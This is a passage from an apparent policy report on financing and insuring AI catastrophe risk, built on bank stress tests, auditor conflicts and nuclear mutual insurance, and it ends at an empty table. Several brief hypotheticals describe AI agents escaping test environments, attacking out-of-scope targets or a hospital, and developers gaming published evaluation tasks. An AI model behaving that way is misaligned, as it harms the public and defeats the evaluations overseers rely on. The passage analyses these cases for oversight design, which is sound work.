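Investors were less sure how much capital each bank needed. Peristiani and colleagues used each bank's February return as a proxy for the shortfall that investors expected. After adjusting for it, they found that banks with larger shortfalls had lower returns when the results came out. The relationship disappears without the adjustment, so the finding depends on the proxy, and it also rests on a sample of only 18 banks. The later journal version, *The Information Value of the Stress Test* (Morgan, Peristiani and Savino, 2014), reaches the same conclusion. Shares of the banks that needed capital probably rose overall because analysts had expected a larger total shortfall, of $100 billion to $200 billion.

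Prices moved more when investors learned what the government would do with the stress test results than when they learned the results themselves. Investors in an AI bond would likewise want to know in advance whether a bad score would raise the coupon, stop a model's release or cause the developer to lose its licence. They might learn more from the score itself than bank investors did, because banks already published detailed accounts and AI developers publish little comparable information.

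### Smaller effects in later tests

*Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests* (Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner, 2015) examined nine dates between 2009 and 2015 on which the Fed published results. Depending on the date, the sample had 17 to 23 tested banks and 39 to 53 large banks that the Fed had not tested.

They measured the size of each unexpected share price movement and ignored its direction. If good results raise one bank's shares by 3% and bad results lower another's by 3%, the average return is zero even though investors learned something about both. On this measure, tested banks' shares moved by an average of 2.75% over three days. That was more than usual on all nine dates, and the difference was statistically significant on seven. Riskier and more indebted banks generally moved more.

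In 2009, however, bank shares had been so volatile for months that their reaction to the stress test results was often not statistically significant. The reaction was clearer when Flannery and colleagues compared it with the calmer period that followed.

Shares of untested banks moved by 2.38% in response to stress test results, almost as much as those of tested banks. The reaction was stronger at banks whose shares usually moved with the tested group. Investors evidently used the results to reassess the whole industry. One AI developer's bad score could similarly raise the price of insurance for rivals that use the same methods.

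Flannery and colleagues also looked at credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a company defaults. These are the closest thing in the study to a catastrophe bond, and their prices moved significantly only in 2009. The researchers suggest that investors considered the later scenarios too unlikely to matter. An AI safety score might likewise move a developer's share price but have little effect on the price of cover against an unlikely disaster.

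Some of the movement in bank shares may have reflected expected dividends rather than safety, because the Fed could stop banks with poor results from paying them. Guerrieri and Modugno (2021) compared the reactions of different assets and found that investors valued the results as information about both resilience and future payouts. However, *Regulatory stress testing and bank performance* reports that Neretina, Sahin and De Haan found no significant market reaction in the United States on the day of release.

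### Dexia passed and then needed a rescue

In July 2011, the European Banking Authority published stress test results for 90 banks. Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, finished the adverse scenario with a capital ratio of 10.4%, more than twice the pass mark of 5%. That October, Belgium agreed to buy Dexia's Belgian bank for €4 billion, and Belgium, France and Luxembourg agreed to guarantee up to €90 billion of the group's borrowing.

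The test measured whether banks had enough capital to absorb losses, not whether they could survive if lenders stopped renewing short-term loans, which Dexia relied on heavily to finance long-term assets. The test also applied its biggest falls in government bond prices to bonds that banks held for trading, but Dexia held most of its bonds as long-term investments.

A well-capitalised bank can fail if it has to sell assets quickly at a discount. For example, a bank might have €100 billion of assets, €10 billion of capital and €40 billion of short-term debt. If its lenders demand their money back at once and buyers will pay only 80% of the assets' book value, the bank has to sell €50 billion of assets to raise €40 billion. The €10 billion loss wipes out its capital, even though none of its borrowers has defaulted.

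A more precise capital ratio would not have helped Dexia's investors, because the test did not measure the danger the bank faced. Similarly, an AI score based on how agents behave in simulations could be accurate without measuring whether thieves could steal the model. Investors would need a list of the catastrophic risks that the score does not cover, and they should not assume that an untested risk is low.

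### When disclosure removes the chance to share a risk

In a 2014 review of the theory of stress test disclosure, Goldstein and Sapra warned, according to Flannery and colleagues, that publishing results could make banks less willing to insure one another, encourage managers to choose assets that score well, and discourage investors from doing their own research.

The danger to insurance is called the Hirshleifer effect, after the economist Jack Hirshleifer, who modelled it in 1971. In a simple example, two AI developers each have $80 million in cash. One has a hidden flaw that will cause $100 million of damage next year, but nobody, including the developers, knows which one. They can agree to split the cost, or an auditor can identify the flawed company before they sign.

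| | Flawed developer's remaining cash | Sound developer's remaining cash | Damage left unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree to share before the audit | $30 million | $30 million | $0 |
| The auditor publishes first | $0 | $80 million | $20 million |

If the auditor publishes first, the sound company has no reason to share the loss, so the flawed one goes bankrupt and the victims bear part of the cost.

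The example assumes nobody can fix the flaw. If the flawed developer could fix it for $10 million, publishing first would be much better, because the two companies would keep $150 million between them and nobody would be hurt. Disclosure is therefore more valuable for AI than for hurricanes if the developer can act on what the auditor finds.

The same effect can occur in a bond market even if cover remains available. Suppose investors know that one of two developers has a 9% yearly chance of a total loss and the other a 1% chance, but not which is which. If investors charge no risk premium, each developer would pay $5 million a year for $100 million of cover. After an audit reveals which is riskier, one would pay $9 million and the other $1 million. The average price is still $5 million, but neither developer can now insure itself against turning out to be the riskier one.

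Disclosure before the sale still helps reduce adverse selection, where the developer already knows more than investors do. A bond's terms could therefore require the developer to disclose its existing records before the sale, with the coupon fixed before auditors run new tests. But a fixed coupon would remove the incentive to improve that the Catastrophic Risk Index is meant to provide.

Flannery and colleagues found no sign that tested banks reduced their borrowing from or lending to other banks after the Fed began publishing stress test results, so the Hirshleifer effect may be small in practice. But most of their data come from fairly good years for banks, and they could not rule out different results in a crisis.

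### Publishing the test as well as the result

A bank that knows exactly how the Fed calculates losses can look for assets whose losses the Fed's model underestimates. Suppose a bank expects to lose 6% on its commercial property loans and 8% on its credit card loans in a severe recession, while the Fed's model predicts 6% for property but only 3% for cards. If the bank moves $10 billion from property to cards, the Fed's estimate of the loss on that money falls from $600 million to $300 million, while the bank's own estimate rises from $600 million to $800 million.

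The Fed long kept the details of its models private, partly to prevent this. Mondaq's *Federal Reserve requests comment on proposal to enhance the transparency and accountability* reports that several business groups sued, claiming the secrecy violated the law on how federal agencies make rules. In October 2025, the Fed's board voted 6–1 to propose publishing its models and scenarios every year and inviting comments on material changes, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed advances proposal to add transparency to large bank stress tests* (2025).

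Supporters of disclosure had a reasonable case. The Federal Reserve (2025) argues that it would increase confidence in the test's fairness and let the public help improve the models. A mistake in a secret model can also do harm. If the model exaggerates losses on small business loans, for example, banks may stop making worthwhile loans.

Barr, who cast the dissenting vote, predicts in his *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025) that banks will move into assets whose risks the models underestimate and use temporary hedges to look safer when they are tested. He also fears a "model monoculture", in which banks copy the Fed's models, neglect their own and overlook the same risks.

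Barr expects the public comments to be one-sided too, because banks will object when a model is too harsh and keep quiet when it is too lenient. Suppose a model has ten errors of equal size, five too harsh and five too lenient, which cancel out. If banks point out the harsh errors and the Fed corrects them, only the lenient ones remain, so the overall estimate is worse even though the model has half as many errors.

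Barr saw signs of leniency in the proposal. With the new credit, market and operational risk models, banks' projected capital in the 2024 or 2025 tests would have been about $115 billion higher. According to the proposal, changes to the revenue model would largely offset this increase. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the model would use figures from the banks, which would have an incentive to be optimistic.

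There is little direct evidence of gaming so far. Flannery and colleagues found that tested banks did not significantly change their mix of loans in response to the results. But they had only totals for each type of loan, so they would have missed a shift to riskier borrowers within a type. Their data also end in 2015, long before the Fed proposed to publish its full models, so they are weak evidence of how banks will use those models.

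### What the Fed did in 2026

In February 2026, the Fed finalised that year's stress test scenario and froze banks' capital buffers until 2027, when it could recalculate them with models that reflected public comments. According to FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*, one official acknowledged that publishing scenarios early could encourage banks to adjust their balance sheets, but said the freeze reduced that risk for the year. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, objected that the freeze kept buffers at "outdated levels".

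Campbell (2026) reports in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* that the banks' total capital fell by less in the June results than in any test since the Fed reformed the system in 2020. The banks may have become safer, or the test may have become easier, as Barr had said that the proposed 2026 scenario was at the mild end of the range. An AI developer's improving score would be just as hard to interpret if the test changed from year to year.

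The board approved the final rules on 30 September by another 6–1 vote (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). On 3 December, the banking groups told the court they were dropping their lawsuit (Hill, 2026, *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul*).

The Brazilian outlet TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade* describes two other changes in the final rules. The Fed will test banks with large trading businesses against two market shocks each year and count the larger loss, so a bank gains less by preparing for only one shock. From 2028, the Fed will also average each bank's two most recent results. It expects the reforms to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing the total.

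Averaging two years of results could alone halve the swings if results varied independently from year to year, but it also delays the response to real changes. If a bank's tested loss jumps from 3% to 7%, its average rises only to 5% in the first year. Averaging would suit AI even less, because it would combine the score of a developer's current model with that of a model it may already have retired.

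Orrick's *Fed's Barr calls for preserving 'dynamism' and 'credibility' in bank stress testing* (2025) reports that Barr proposed another way to reduce gaming: separating capital buffers from the stress test, so that banks would have less to gain from a better result. An AI regulator could publish safety scores without linking them to a bond's coupon, although investors would probably still consider the scores.

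A regulator could also publish the scoring rules for an AI test and a sample of its tasks, and keep the rest secret. For example, a developer's models might attack out-of-scope targets in 30% of both the published and the secret tasks one year. If the rate fell the next year to 5% on the published tasks but only to 25% on the secret ones, most of the apparent improvement would be specific to the published tasks, and investors should use the 25% figure. The regulator would have to replace the secret tasks regularly, since developers could learn about them from their own models' test records.

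### Whether a public score discourages private research

An official score can discourage private research even when private researchers would have produced better information. Suppose an investor can spend $200,000 on a study that would improve her returns by $300,000. If a free public score already reveals half of what she would learn, the study is worth only $150,000 to her, so she cancels it and the other half of the information never reaches the market.

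Flannery and colleagues studied whether stress tests affected share analysts' coverage and earnings forecasts for banks with more than $10 billion in assets between 2006 and 2015. The banks in the original stress test gained about four more analysts each than other large banks did. Those that joined the test in 2014 gained about one, although that result is statistically weaker. Analysts' forecasts did not become significantly less accurate, and analysts did not disagree significantly more. The published results may have given them more material to work with.

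This is encouraging, but it may not carry over to catastrophe bonds. Bank analysts forecast quarterly earnings, so they regularly find out whether they were right, and thousands of shareholders want their work. An AI catastrophe bond would have few investors, and its analysts might wait decades to learn whether their estimates were accurate. Publishing the data behind a score would help, because an analyst could then challenge the score without collecting the data again.

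### Raters who depend on the companies they rate

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled thousands of mortgages and sold bonds backed by the borrowers' payments. They divided each bundle into layers, with the lower layers absorbing losses first, so that the top layers could earn the highest credit rating. The banks paid the rating agencies for these ratings.

Few investors in mortgage securities examined the underlying mortgages. In a 2009 speech quoted by Peristiani and colleagues, William Dudley, then president of the New York Fed, blamed opacity for "an undue reliance on credit ratings". Moody's gave thousands of mortgage securities its top rating in 2006, and the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83% of them were later downgraded.

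The rating agencies made serious mistakes about house prices and about how many borrowers could default together. But letting the issuer choose its rater can bias ratings even if every rater is honest. Suppose a bond's true expected loss is 2%, and each of three agencies is equally likely to estimate 1%, 2% or 3%, independently of the others. The issuer asks all three for a preliminary opinion and hires the one with the lowest estimate. The published estimate will average 1.33%. If an AI developer issued a $100 million bond priced at four times the published expected loss, choosing the rater this way would save it about $2.7 million a year.

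Investors could allow for the bias if they knew how many agencies the issuer had asked for a rating. A bond contract could therefore require the developer to disclose every preliminary rating it received.

### How well the remedies would work

Rotation limits how long an auditor can work for one company. An auditor that earns $3 million a year from a developer and expects to stay for ten years stands to lose an average of $13.5 million in future fees if it gives an unfavourable report. With a three-year limit, the average is $3 million. But the developer still chooses the next auditor, so it can look for a lenient one. Each new auditor also has to learn how the company works, and few organisations are qualified to audit a frontier developer.

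A ban on consulting stops auditors from softening their reports to win other business. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services. After Enron collapsed, Congress prohibited auditors of listed companies from selling most kinds of consulting to their audit clients. A similar rule would be sensible for AI auditors that also help developers build safeguards. A consulting ban would have done less to improve mortgage ratings, because the rating agencies' main conflict of interest came from the rating fee itself.

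In **peer review**, other auditors check an auditor's work. American accounting firms used to review one another, and Deloitte gave Andersen a favourable review around the time of Enron's collapse. Congress then created a public board to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. Peer reviewers can catch careless work, but they would find nothing wrong in the example of the three rating agencies, because each agency did its job honestly and the bias came from the issuer's choice among them.

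Assignment by a neutral party, which Papyshev and colleagues suggest for AI risk bonds, removes that choice. In the example, a randomly assigned agency's estimate would average 2%, the true figure. Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission in 2010 to study such a system for ratings of structured debt, but the commission never adopted one.

Better evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues ran an experiment with the state regulator on several hundred factories. For a randomly selected group, the regulator assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories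 reduced their emissions.

The experiment changed several things at once, so its results do not isolate the effect of assigning auditors. Rechecking may have mattered just as much, and it is harder to do with an AI developer. An inspector can return to a factory and measure the smoke again, but a second AI auditor would need access to the same model version, logs and staff. An assignment rule for AI bonds should therefore also require the developer to preserve the model version and logs and to admit a second auditor without notice.

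## Confidential safety ratings in nuclear insurance

The US nuclear industry keeps its safety ratings secret, but an insurer uses them. The arrangement dates from the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, when a reactor lost cooling water and about half of its core melted. The owner had $300 million of property insurance for a clean-up that cost about $1 billion. Other reactor owners had done nothing wrong, but they faced the same public anger and many new rules.

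The industry responded by creating two organisations. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects every commercial nuclear plant in the country and rates it confidentially. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by its policyholders, covers damage to the plants and receives INPO's reports.

### How INPO inspects and rates a plant

INPO describes its methods in a chapter of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses the plants.

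INPO carries out a major inspection of each plant about every two years. Full peer reviews, which have traditionally involved 18 to 25 experts, alternate with smaller site visits. A site visit has a core team of four, and INPO sends more people if the plant has been performing badly. Inspectors watch operating crews handle simulated emergencies and observe the plant at busy times, such as when it shuts down to refuel. They also examine maintenance, engineering, training, fire protection and the behaviour of managers. INPO's standards often go beyond what the law requires.

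Many of the inspectors work at other plants. INPO expected to borrow about 650 people for short assignments in 2025, and about a third of its technical staff are on loan for 18 to 24 months.

At the end of a visit, the team gives the plant an overall rating from 1 (the best) to 5 and presents the results to the owner's chief executive. The team often adds subjective comments about problems that have not yet affected performance. Between visits, INPO monitors operating data and sends the plant's managers a summary twice a quarter.

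| Recipient | What INPO provides |
|---|---|
| The plant's owner | The rating, the full report and the inspectors' comments |
| NEIL | Evaluation reports and other data |
| Other members | Lessons from events, but not the details of a plant's evaluation |
| NRC | Some general documents and operating data, and a chance to observe some inspections if the owner agrees |
| Investors and the public | No plant's rating or report |

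If INPO discovers that a plant has broken federal rules, it still tells the owner to report the violation and makes sure the NRC learns of it.

A plant that performs badly gets closer monitoring and a recovery plan. If its managers do not respond, INPO's chief executive can go to the owner's chief executive and then to the owner's board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the owner's membership.

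### What a bad rating does to a plant's insurance

Suspension from INPO could threaten a plant's licence. Trout reports that a company must belong to INPO to buy a NEIL policy. A suspended company would struggle to find another insurer, since NEIL writes essentially all property insurance for US nuclear utilities, according to the rating agency AM Best, cited in Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024). NRC rules require each site to have $1.06 billion of property insurance or equivalent protection, or the amount generally available from private sources, whichever is less.

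The effect of ratings on premiums is less clear. INPO says that its evaluation results affect members' insurance rates and that NEIL checks its reports for problems that could affect a plant's insurability. Trout, citing research by John Gudgel, also says that the inspections inform NEIL's premiums. These statements are good evidence of a link, but they include no formula or typical discount, so an outsider cannot tell whether moving from a 3 to a 1 saves a plant 2% or 30% on its premiums.

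Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited's *Primary Property and Decontamination Liability Insurance Policy* (2014), which is in the NRC's files, set a one-year premium of $4,785,000 for the South Texas Project, a plant with two reactors. A 10% discount for a better rating would have saved the plant $478,500. With about 2,500 megawatts of capacity and an assumed electricity price of $40 per megawatt-hour, the plant earns that much in about five hours and the whole premium in about two days. The plant probably had other policies, but even a large discount would matter much less to its owner than avoiding a shutdown.

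The South Texas policy also has a retrospective premium adjustment of $47,850,000, ten times the annual premium. A mutual can demand this extra money from its members if claims exceed its funds. If 50 sites had the same terms, NEIL could raise about $2.4 billion after a disaster at any one of them. Each owner therefore has a financial interest in how the others run their plants.

### Why the industry wants secrecy

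INPO argues that plant staff speak frankly only if they trust it to use what they say "privately and constructively". For example, an operator who knows that night crews often skip a check would be less likely to tell an inspector if the remark might appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. In its rules, INPO tells members to keep its reports within their own organisations, not to use its information for competitive advantage, and to avoid bringing its documents into litigation.

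Sharing reports with NEIL somewhat weakens this argument, because a frank admission could raise the plant's premium. The system may work partly because the premium at stake is small. If a bad rating cost an owner $50 million a year, managers would have a much stronger reason to coach their staff before an inspection. An AI bond whose coupon depended heavily on confidential interviews would have the same problem.

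Peer pressure also works in private. In *Hostages of Each Other*, a history of INPO, the political scientist Joseph Rees describes meetings where chief executives learned how one another's plants had scored. An executive might tolerate a poor score if only an inspector had seen it, but not if his peers had too. INPO now says it does not share the details of a plant's evaluation, so it is unclear how much executives still learn about one another's results.

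Utilities care about one another's nuclear plants because another accident could harm every utility. According to INPO's earlier account in the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, recognizing this motivated utilities to support INPO and give it authority to press individual members for change.

A shared reputation can also give companies a reason to hide problems. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging information about both companies began to emerge in court. Trout reports that other plant owners pressed the two companies to settle, and they did. The settlement protected the industry's image, but the public learned less about what had gone wrong.

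### Did INPO make the plants safer?

No US commercial reactor has melted down since 1979. In 1980, US reactors generated less than 60% of what they could have. By the end of 2024, according to INPO, the typical plant was available to produce more than 93% of its maximum output, and radiation doses and industrial accidents were near record lows. INPO also reports that emergency shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two record-low years, and that the industry is finding it hard to meet its target of halving significant events from the 2021 level.

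The absence of another US meltdown since Three Mile Island is weaker evidence that the risk has fallen than it looks. US commercial reactors had operated for roughly 500 reactor-years before that accident and have operated for about 4,500 since. If the risk per reactor-year had never changed, a single meltdown over the whole period would have had about a 10% chance of falling in the first 500 reactor-years. Counting the partial meltdown of the Fermi 1 demonstration reactor in 1966 lowers this to about 1%, because both accidents would have to fall in the early period. The risk has probably fallen, but the strength of the evidence depends on whether Fermi 1 counts.

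INPO's share of the improvement is harder still to determine. After 1979, the NRC also tightened its rules on operator training, emergency procedures and control rooms. Operators gained decades of experience, and companies that specialised in nuclear power bought plants from small utilities. Every licensed operator has belonged to INPO throughout, so researchers have no US plants outside INPO for comparison.

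Closures also raise the average without making any plant better. Suppose five plants are available 95%, 95%, 90%, 70% and 60% of the time, for an average of 82%. If the two worst close, the average rises to 93%.

INPO's targeted programmes provide slightly better evidence. When mistakes in basic reactor operation increased in 2016, INPO visited more than 20 sites over the next two years, and it says that performance improved and stayed better. But INPO starts such programmes after performance has worsened, and performance sometimes recovers without intervention.

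Inspectors can also miss a serious problem. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressurised water. The corrosion had developed for years while both the NRC and INPO oversaw the plant. In 2003, INPO launched a programme of visits focused on this kind of leak.

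### Critical Mass and Argus Leader

INPO gave some of its reports to the NRC on condition that the agency keep them confidential. In 1984, the Critical Mass Energy Project, a public-interest group that campaigned on nuclear safety, requested them under the Freedom of Information Act. The requested reports covered safety-related events at plants, not the plants' ratings.

The act lets anyone request records from federal agencies, but it exempts confidential commercial information. Since 1974, courts had generally treated information as confidential only if releasing it would probably make it harder for the government to get such information in the future or would substantially harm the supplier's competitive position.

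In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 7 to 4 for the NRC. It kept the 1974 test for information that companies must give the government. But it held that an agency may withhold information a company provides voluntarily if the company would not customarily release it to the public. INPO did not customarily release its reports, so the NRC could keep them secret, even though it could have forced the utilities to supply similar information.

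The Supreme Court extended similar protection to compulsory disclosures in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop received in food stamp payments. The court voted 6 to 3 to reject the requirement to show substantial competitive harm. It held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. It did not decide whether information could qualify without such a promise.

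A federal law might require AI developers to report near misses to an agency without saying whether the reports are public. Under the 1974 test, a journalist would have had a reasonable chance of getting reports whose release would only embarrass the developers. The agency could now withhold the reports more easily if it had promised confidentiality, although a 2016 amendment requires it to foresee some harm from releasing them. Congress could still write a publication requirement into the law.

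Some early INPO evaluations did become public. NRC (2020), a file the agency released in response to another request, includes evaluations of the Browns Ferry plant from 1982 and the Hatch plant from 1983. The act covers only records that federal agencies hold, so it gives nobody a right to see files held by INPO or NEIL.

### A mutual insurer for AI developers

Trout wants frontier developers to form a mutual like NEIL. He proposes that the government require each of the few leading developers to carry at least about $2 billion of insurance against specified catastrophes. The policies could not exclude biological weapons attacks or the failure of critical infrastructure, as ordinary policies often do. Developers could not meet the requirement with a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because one would put little pressure on the parent to be careful.

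Insurers told Trout that a few of them might offer up to a few hundred million dollars of cover, at a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the policy limit. He expects the market to fail well before cover reaches $2 billion. Developers could then create a mutual, which would return any surplus to them. If they did not, the government could force insurers to form a joint pool, which would probably charge more.

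He gives several reasons to prefer a mutual. Its members know the technology better than outside insurers do, and their engineers could work at the mutual on loan, as nuclear staff do at INPO. A single developer may underinvest in safety research because its rivals also benefit, whereas a mutual would gain from lower losses at all its members. Members would also elect the mutual's board, which would give them some say over a rival about to act recklessly.

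The nuclear record gives this some support. American Nuclear Insurers, an investor-owned insurer, already covered plants' liability to the public when the Three Mile Island accident happened. Trout takes this as a sign that mutuals do better, but he is relying on a single accident. He also notes that the insurer employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums based on what it finds.

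NEIL is an indirect precedent for an AI mutual because it mainly insures damage to its members' own property, while an AI mutual would pay for harm to other people, at a cost that would depend on court decisions. A closer nuclear precedent is the pool Congress created in 1975, in which all plant owners share the liability to the public for a large accident at any plant. Owners pay into this pool only after an accident. Trout points out that the owners didn't set up an effective system for policing one another until after Three Mile Island, so sharing the liability was apparently not enough to make them do it.

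A mutual with five members would also be fragile. Suppose each member has $2 billion of cover and a 2% yearly chance of a full claim. Expected claims are $200 million a year, so each member's premium would be $40 million. If the mutual could demand another ten premiums from each member after a loss, as in the South Texas policy, it could raise $2 billion, enough for one full claim. But if two members shared a flawed method, both could make full claims, totaling $4 billion.

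Having few members gives each one more reason to watch the others. If five members shared a rival's $2 billion loss equally, each would pay $400 million, compared with $40 million if there were 50 members. But $400 million is only 0.3% of the cash and short-term investments that Anthropic held in September 2026, so developers that rich would probably not police one another for the money alone.

### Rivalry, speed and the missing regulator

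Frontier developers share a reputation, as Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus. Trout sees the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, as the beginnings of an AI equivalent of INPO, but says it has a very long way to go.

Rivalry is a bigger obstacle to peer inspection in AI than it was in nuclear power. In 1979, most US utilities were regional monopolies, so a utility in Georgia lost nothing by showing one in Ohio how it maintained its pumps. INPO says plants have continued to share lessons even where they now compete, but they all sell the same electricity. An OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic might see training methods worth billions of dollars. A mutual could use permanent staff instead, but they would lack much of the current expertise that makes peer inspection attractive. Developers would also need assurance that cooperating on safety would not break competition law. Trout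 thinks a government mandate could provide that assurance.

AI also changes too fast for inspections every two years. A reactor may run for 60 years, and what an inspector learns about its pumps stays useful for a long time. Brundage and colleagues say that some findings of an AI audit could become misleading within days or weeks. INPO's continuous monitoring would suit AI better, but even a summary issued twice a quarter could describe a model that the developer had already replaced.

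The lack of a strong AI regulator may matter most. Trout says that the threat of government action helps sustain the nuclear system, and he cites a case from Rees in which INPO got a plant owner's top executives removed by passing damaging information to the NRC, which can shut plants down. No US agency licenses frontier models, and New York and Illinois will impose only small fines on developers that operate without registering. A developer expelled by a mutual could keep operating unless the law made insurance a condition of operating, as Trout proposes, and gave someone the power to enforce it.

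### No price for outsiders

NEIL is owned by its members and sets premiums using confidential reports. Nobody can trade on a different view of the risk, so the premiums are not market prices. Outside researchers cannot test whether plants with poor ratings later have more accidents, so they cannot tell whether NEIL is right to rely on the ratings as much as it does. If INPO's inspectors and NEIL's underwriters overlooked the same danger, no outside investor would have the data to notice.

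The regulator publishes a separate assessment. *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors in Second Performance* (Davies, 2026) reports that the NRC put five reactors in the second of its five categories for 2025, which means extra inspections. One of them was at the South Texas Project, so anyone can look up that reactor's regulatory category and the plant's 2014 premium, but not its INPO rating. AI developers have no comparable public grade, so an AI mutual that kept its ratings secret would leave outsiders with much less information.

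Secrecy would also prevent a careful developer from benefiting fully from a good rating. The mutual might charge the developer less, but under rules like INPO's, the developer could not show the rating to customers or bond investors. They would still have trouble telling it apart from a careless rival, so investors would charge both similar interest.

A mutual might one day want to sell catastrophe bonds itself, to cover losses beyond what its members could pay. Investors would then have to price a risk that only the mutual had examined. They might be somewhat reassured if the members had to bear the first $2 billion of losses, because the members would then have a strong reason to assess the risk carefully. But investors would still need at least some of the mutual's data to estimate how likely losses were to exceed $2 billion.

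## Ways to price risk without publishing trade secrets

Nuclear operators show their inspection reports to an insurer they own. An AI developer selling a catastrophe bond would have to satisfy outside investors, and it has several reasons to tell them as little as possible.

### Four costs of disclosure

A developer's best argument for keeping a safety method secret from competitors is that the method may also be a commercial advantage. Customers pay more for agents that reliably follow instructions, so a rival could benefit from reading a full account of how the developer trained them. Theft is also a concern, since Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier AI companies have had research stolen. But investors need to know how often the agents misbehave, and they can estimate a price without knowing the training method. Exposure figures are more sensitive, because a count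 of agent tasks by type of customer would show rivals where the developer's business is growing.

A published score could help attackers even if it left out every technical detail. If it showed that testers needed 40 hours to defeat one company's safeguards and three hours to defeat another's, criminals would know which to attack first. Developers have an especially strong case for secrecy about the security of model weights, because nobody can recall a stolen model. Delaying publication solves part of the problem. Security researchers often give a software company about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, and AI developers could have a similar period. Weaknesses that take longer to fix should be disclosed only to the people who need that information to price the risk.

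Disclosure can also help plaintiffs. If a developer reports that its agents escaped their test environment 40 times and then releases the model anyway, victims of a serious attack could cite the report as proof that the company knew of the danger. American Legal Blogger's *The SEC's Cybersecurity Incident, Governance and Management Reporting Requirements* (2025) warns that the US cyber disclosure rule creates a similar risk, partly because plaintiffs can argue in hindsight that a company did not follow the procedures it described. Developers can fairly object that the company with the most careful records would give plaintiffs the most evidence.

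However, courts can often order companies to produce such records. And if victims could never prove fault, developers would have little liability to insure. Lawmakers could still protect companies that keep careful records. US law, for example, keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about accidents out of damages suits, although plaintiffs can use the underlying facts. Trout and colleagues suggest a voluntary, anonymised database of AI incidents modelled on NASA's system for aviation, with mandatory disclosure of severe incidents.

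The last problem comes from insurers, who now ask AI companies for test results and model cards (documents describing a model's abilities and limits). If a policy incorporates the answers, they can become warranties, and an insurer may refuse a claim because an answer was wrong. For example, a developer might say that all its test agents are isolated from the internet. If one escaped through a misconfigured server and attacked a hospital, the insurer could refuse to pay for the kind of event the developer most wanted covered. The developer could reasonably argue that nobody can guarantee how a model will behave or know what every team is running.

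Better contract wording can address much of this. In Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?*, David Halbreich, a lawyer who represents policyholders, advises them to limit the penalty to material misstatements made knowingly and to rule out cancellation of the whole policy. Investors might find that too generous, because an honest mistake can also lead them to charge too little. British insurance law offers a compromise for misstatements that were neither deliberate nor reckless. If the insurer would have charged more given accurate answers, it can reduce the payout in proportion. If a developer paid $8 million for $100 million of cover, but accurate answers would have raised the price to $10 million, it would receive $80 million on a full claim.

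### Why voluntary disclosure may stop short

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate 1981 papers that sellers may reveal what they know without being forced to. Suppose five developers have expected losses of 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5% a year. Each wants to issue a $100 million bond, and investors charge only the expected loss. Investors know the five figures but not which developer has which, so they charge each developer that doesn't disclose its figure the average for all those that don't.

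| Developers still silent | Yearly price for each | Who would save money by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| All five | $3 million | The 1% and 2% developers |
| 3%, 4% and 5% | $4 million | The 3% developer |
| 4% and 5% | $4.5 million | The 4% developer |
| 5% | $5 million | Nobody |

Each disclosure raises the cost of finance for developers that stay silent, until investors assume that any silent developer is among the riskiest. Economists call this unravelling. It requires that disclosure costs nothing, that investors can verify it, and that they know every developer has the information.

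Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that firms may stay silent when disclosure is costly. Suppose each developer would lose $1.2 million a year in trade secrets by disclosing. The 1% developer still discloses, because its total cost would be $2.2 million, less than the $3 million it would pay if it stayed silent. The price for silent developers then rises to $3.5 million, so the 2% developer also discloses, at a total cost of $3.2 million. That raises the price for the remaining developers to $4 million. Disclosing would cost the 3% developer $4.2 million, so it stays silent, as do the two riskier ones. Investors can no longer assume that a silent developer is the riskiest, since it may have secrets worth protecting.

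Investors could learn even less from a real AI developer's silence. The company with the best safeguards may have the most valuable secrets, and so might be the one that stays quiet. Investors also can't be sure that a developer has measured what they want to know. For example, a company that has never tested its monitors with planted violations has no detection rate to disclose.

A disclosure mandate would make the three developers that stay silent pay $3 million, $4 million and $5 million instead of $4 million each. Their total bill would still be $12 million, but they would also lose $3.6 million in trade secrets. As a group, they would be worse off unless accurate prices made them more careful.

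Accurate prices might encourage the riskiest developer to reduce its risk, because it would save $1 million a year for every percentage point it cut from its expected loss. The benefit to everyone else could be far larger. If a catastrophe would do $10 billion of damage, lowering its yearly chance by one percentage point would be worth $100 million a year on average. The best argument for a mandate is therefore that it could protect potential victims, who have no part in the bond sale.

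Cheaper disclosure could achieve much of the same result. If a confidential arrangement reduced the cost from $1.2 million to $0.4 million, even the 4% developer would disclose, and only the 5% developer would not. Lawmakers writing a mandate should therefore choose who sees each metric as carefully as they choose the metric itself.

### Data rooms

There are at least four ways to give investors useful information without publishing everything.

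| Design | What stays secret | What an investor can check |
|---|---|---|
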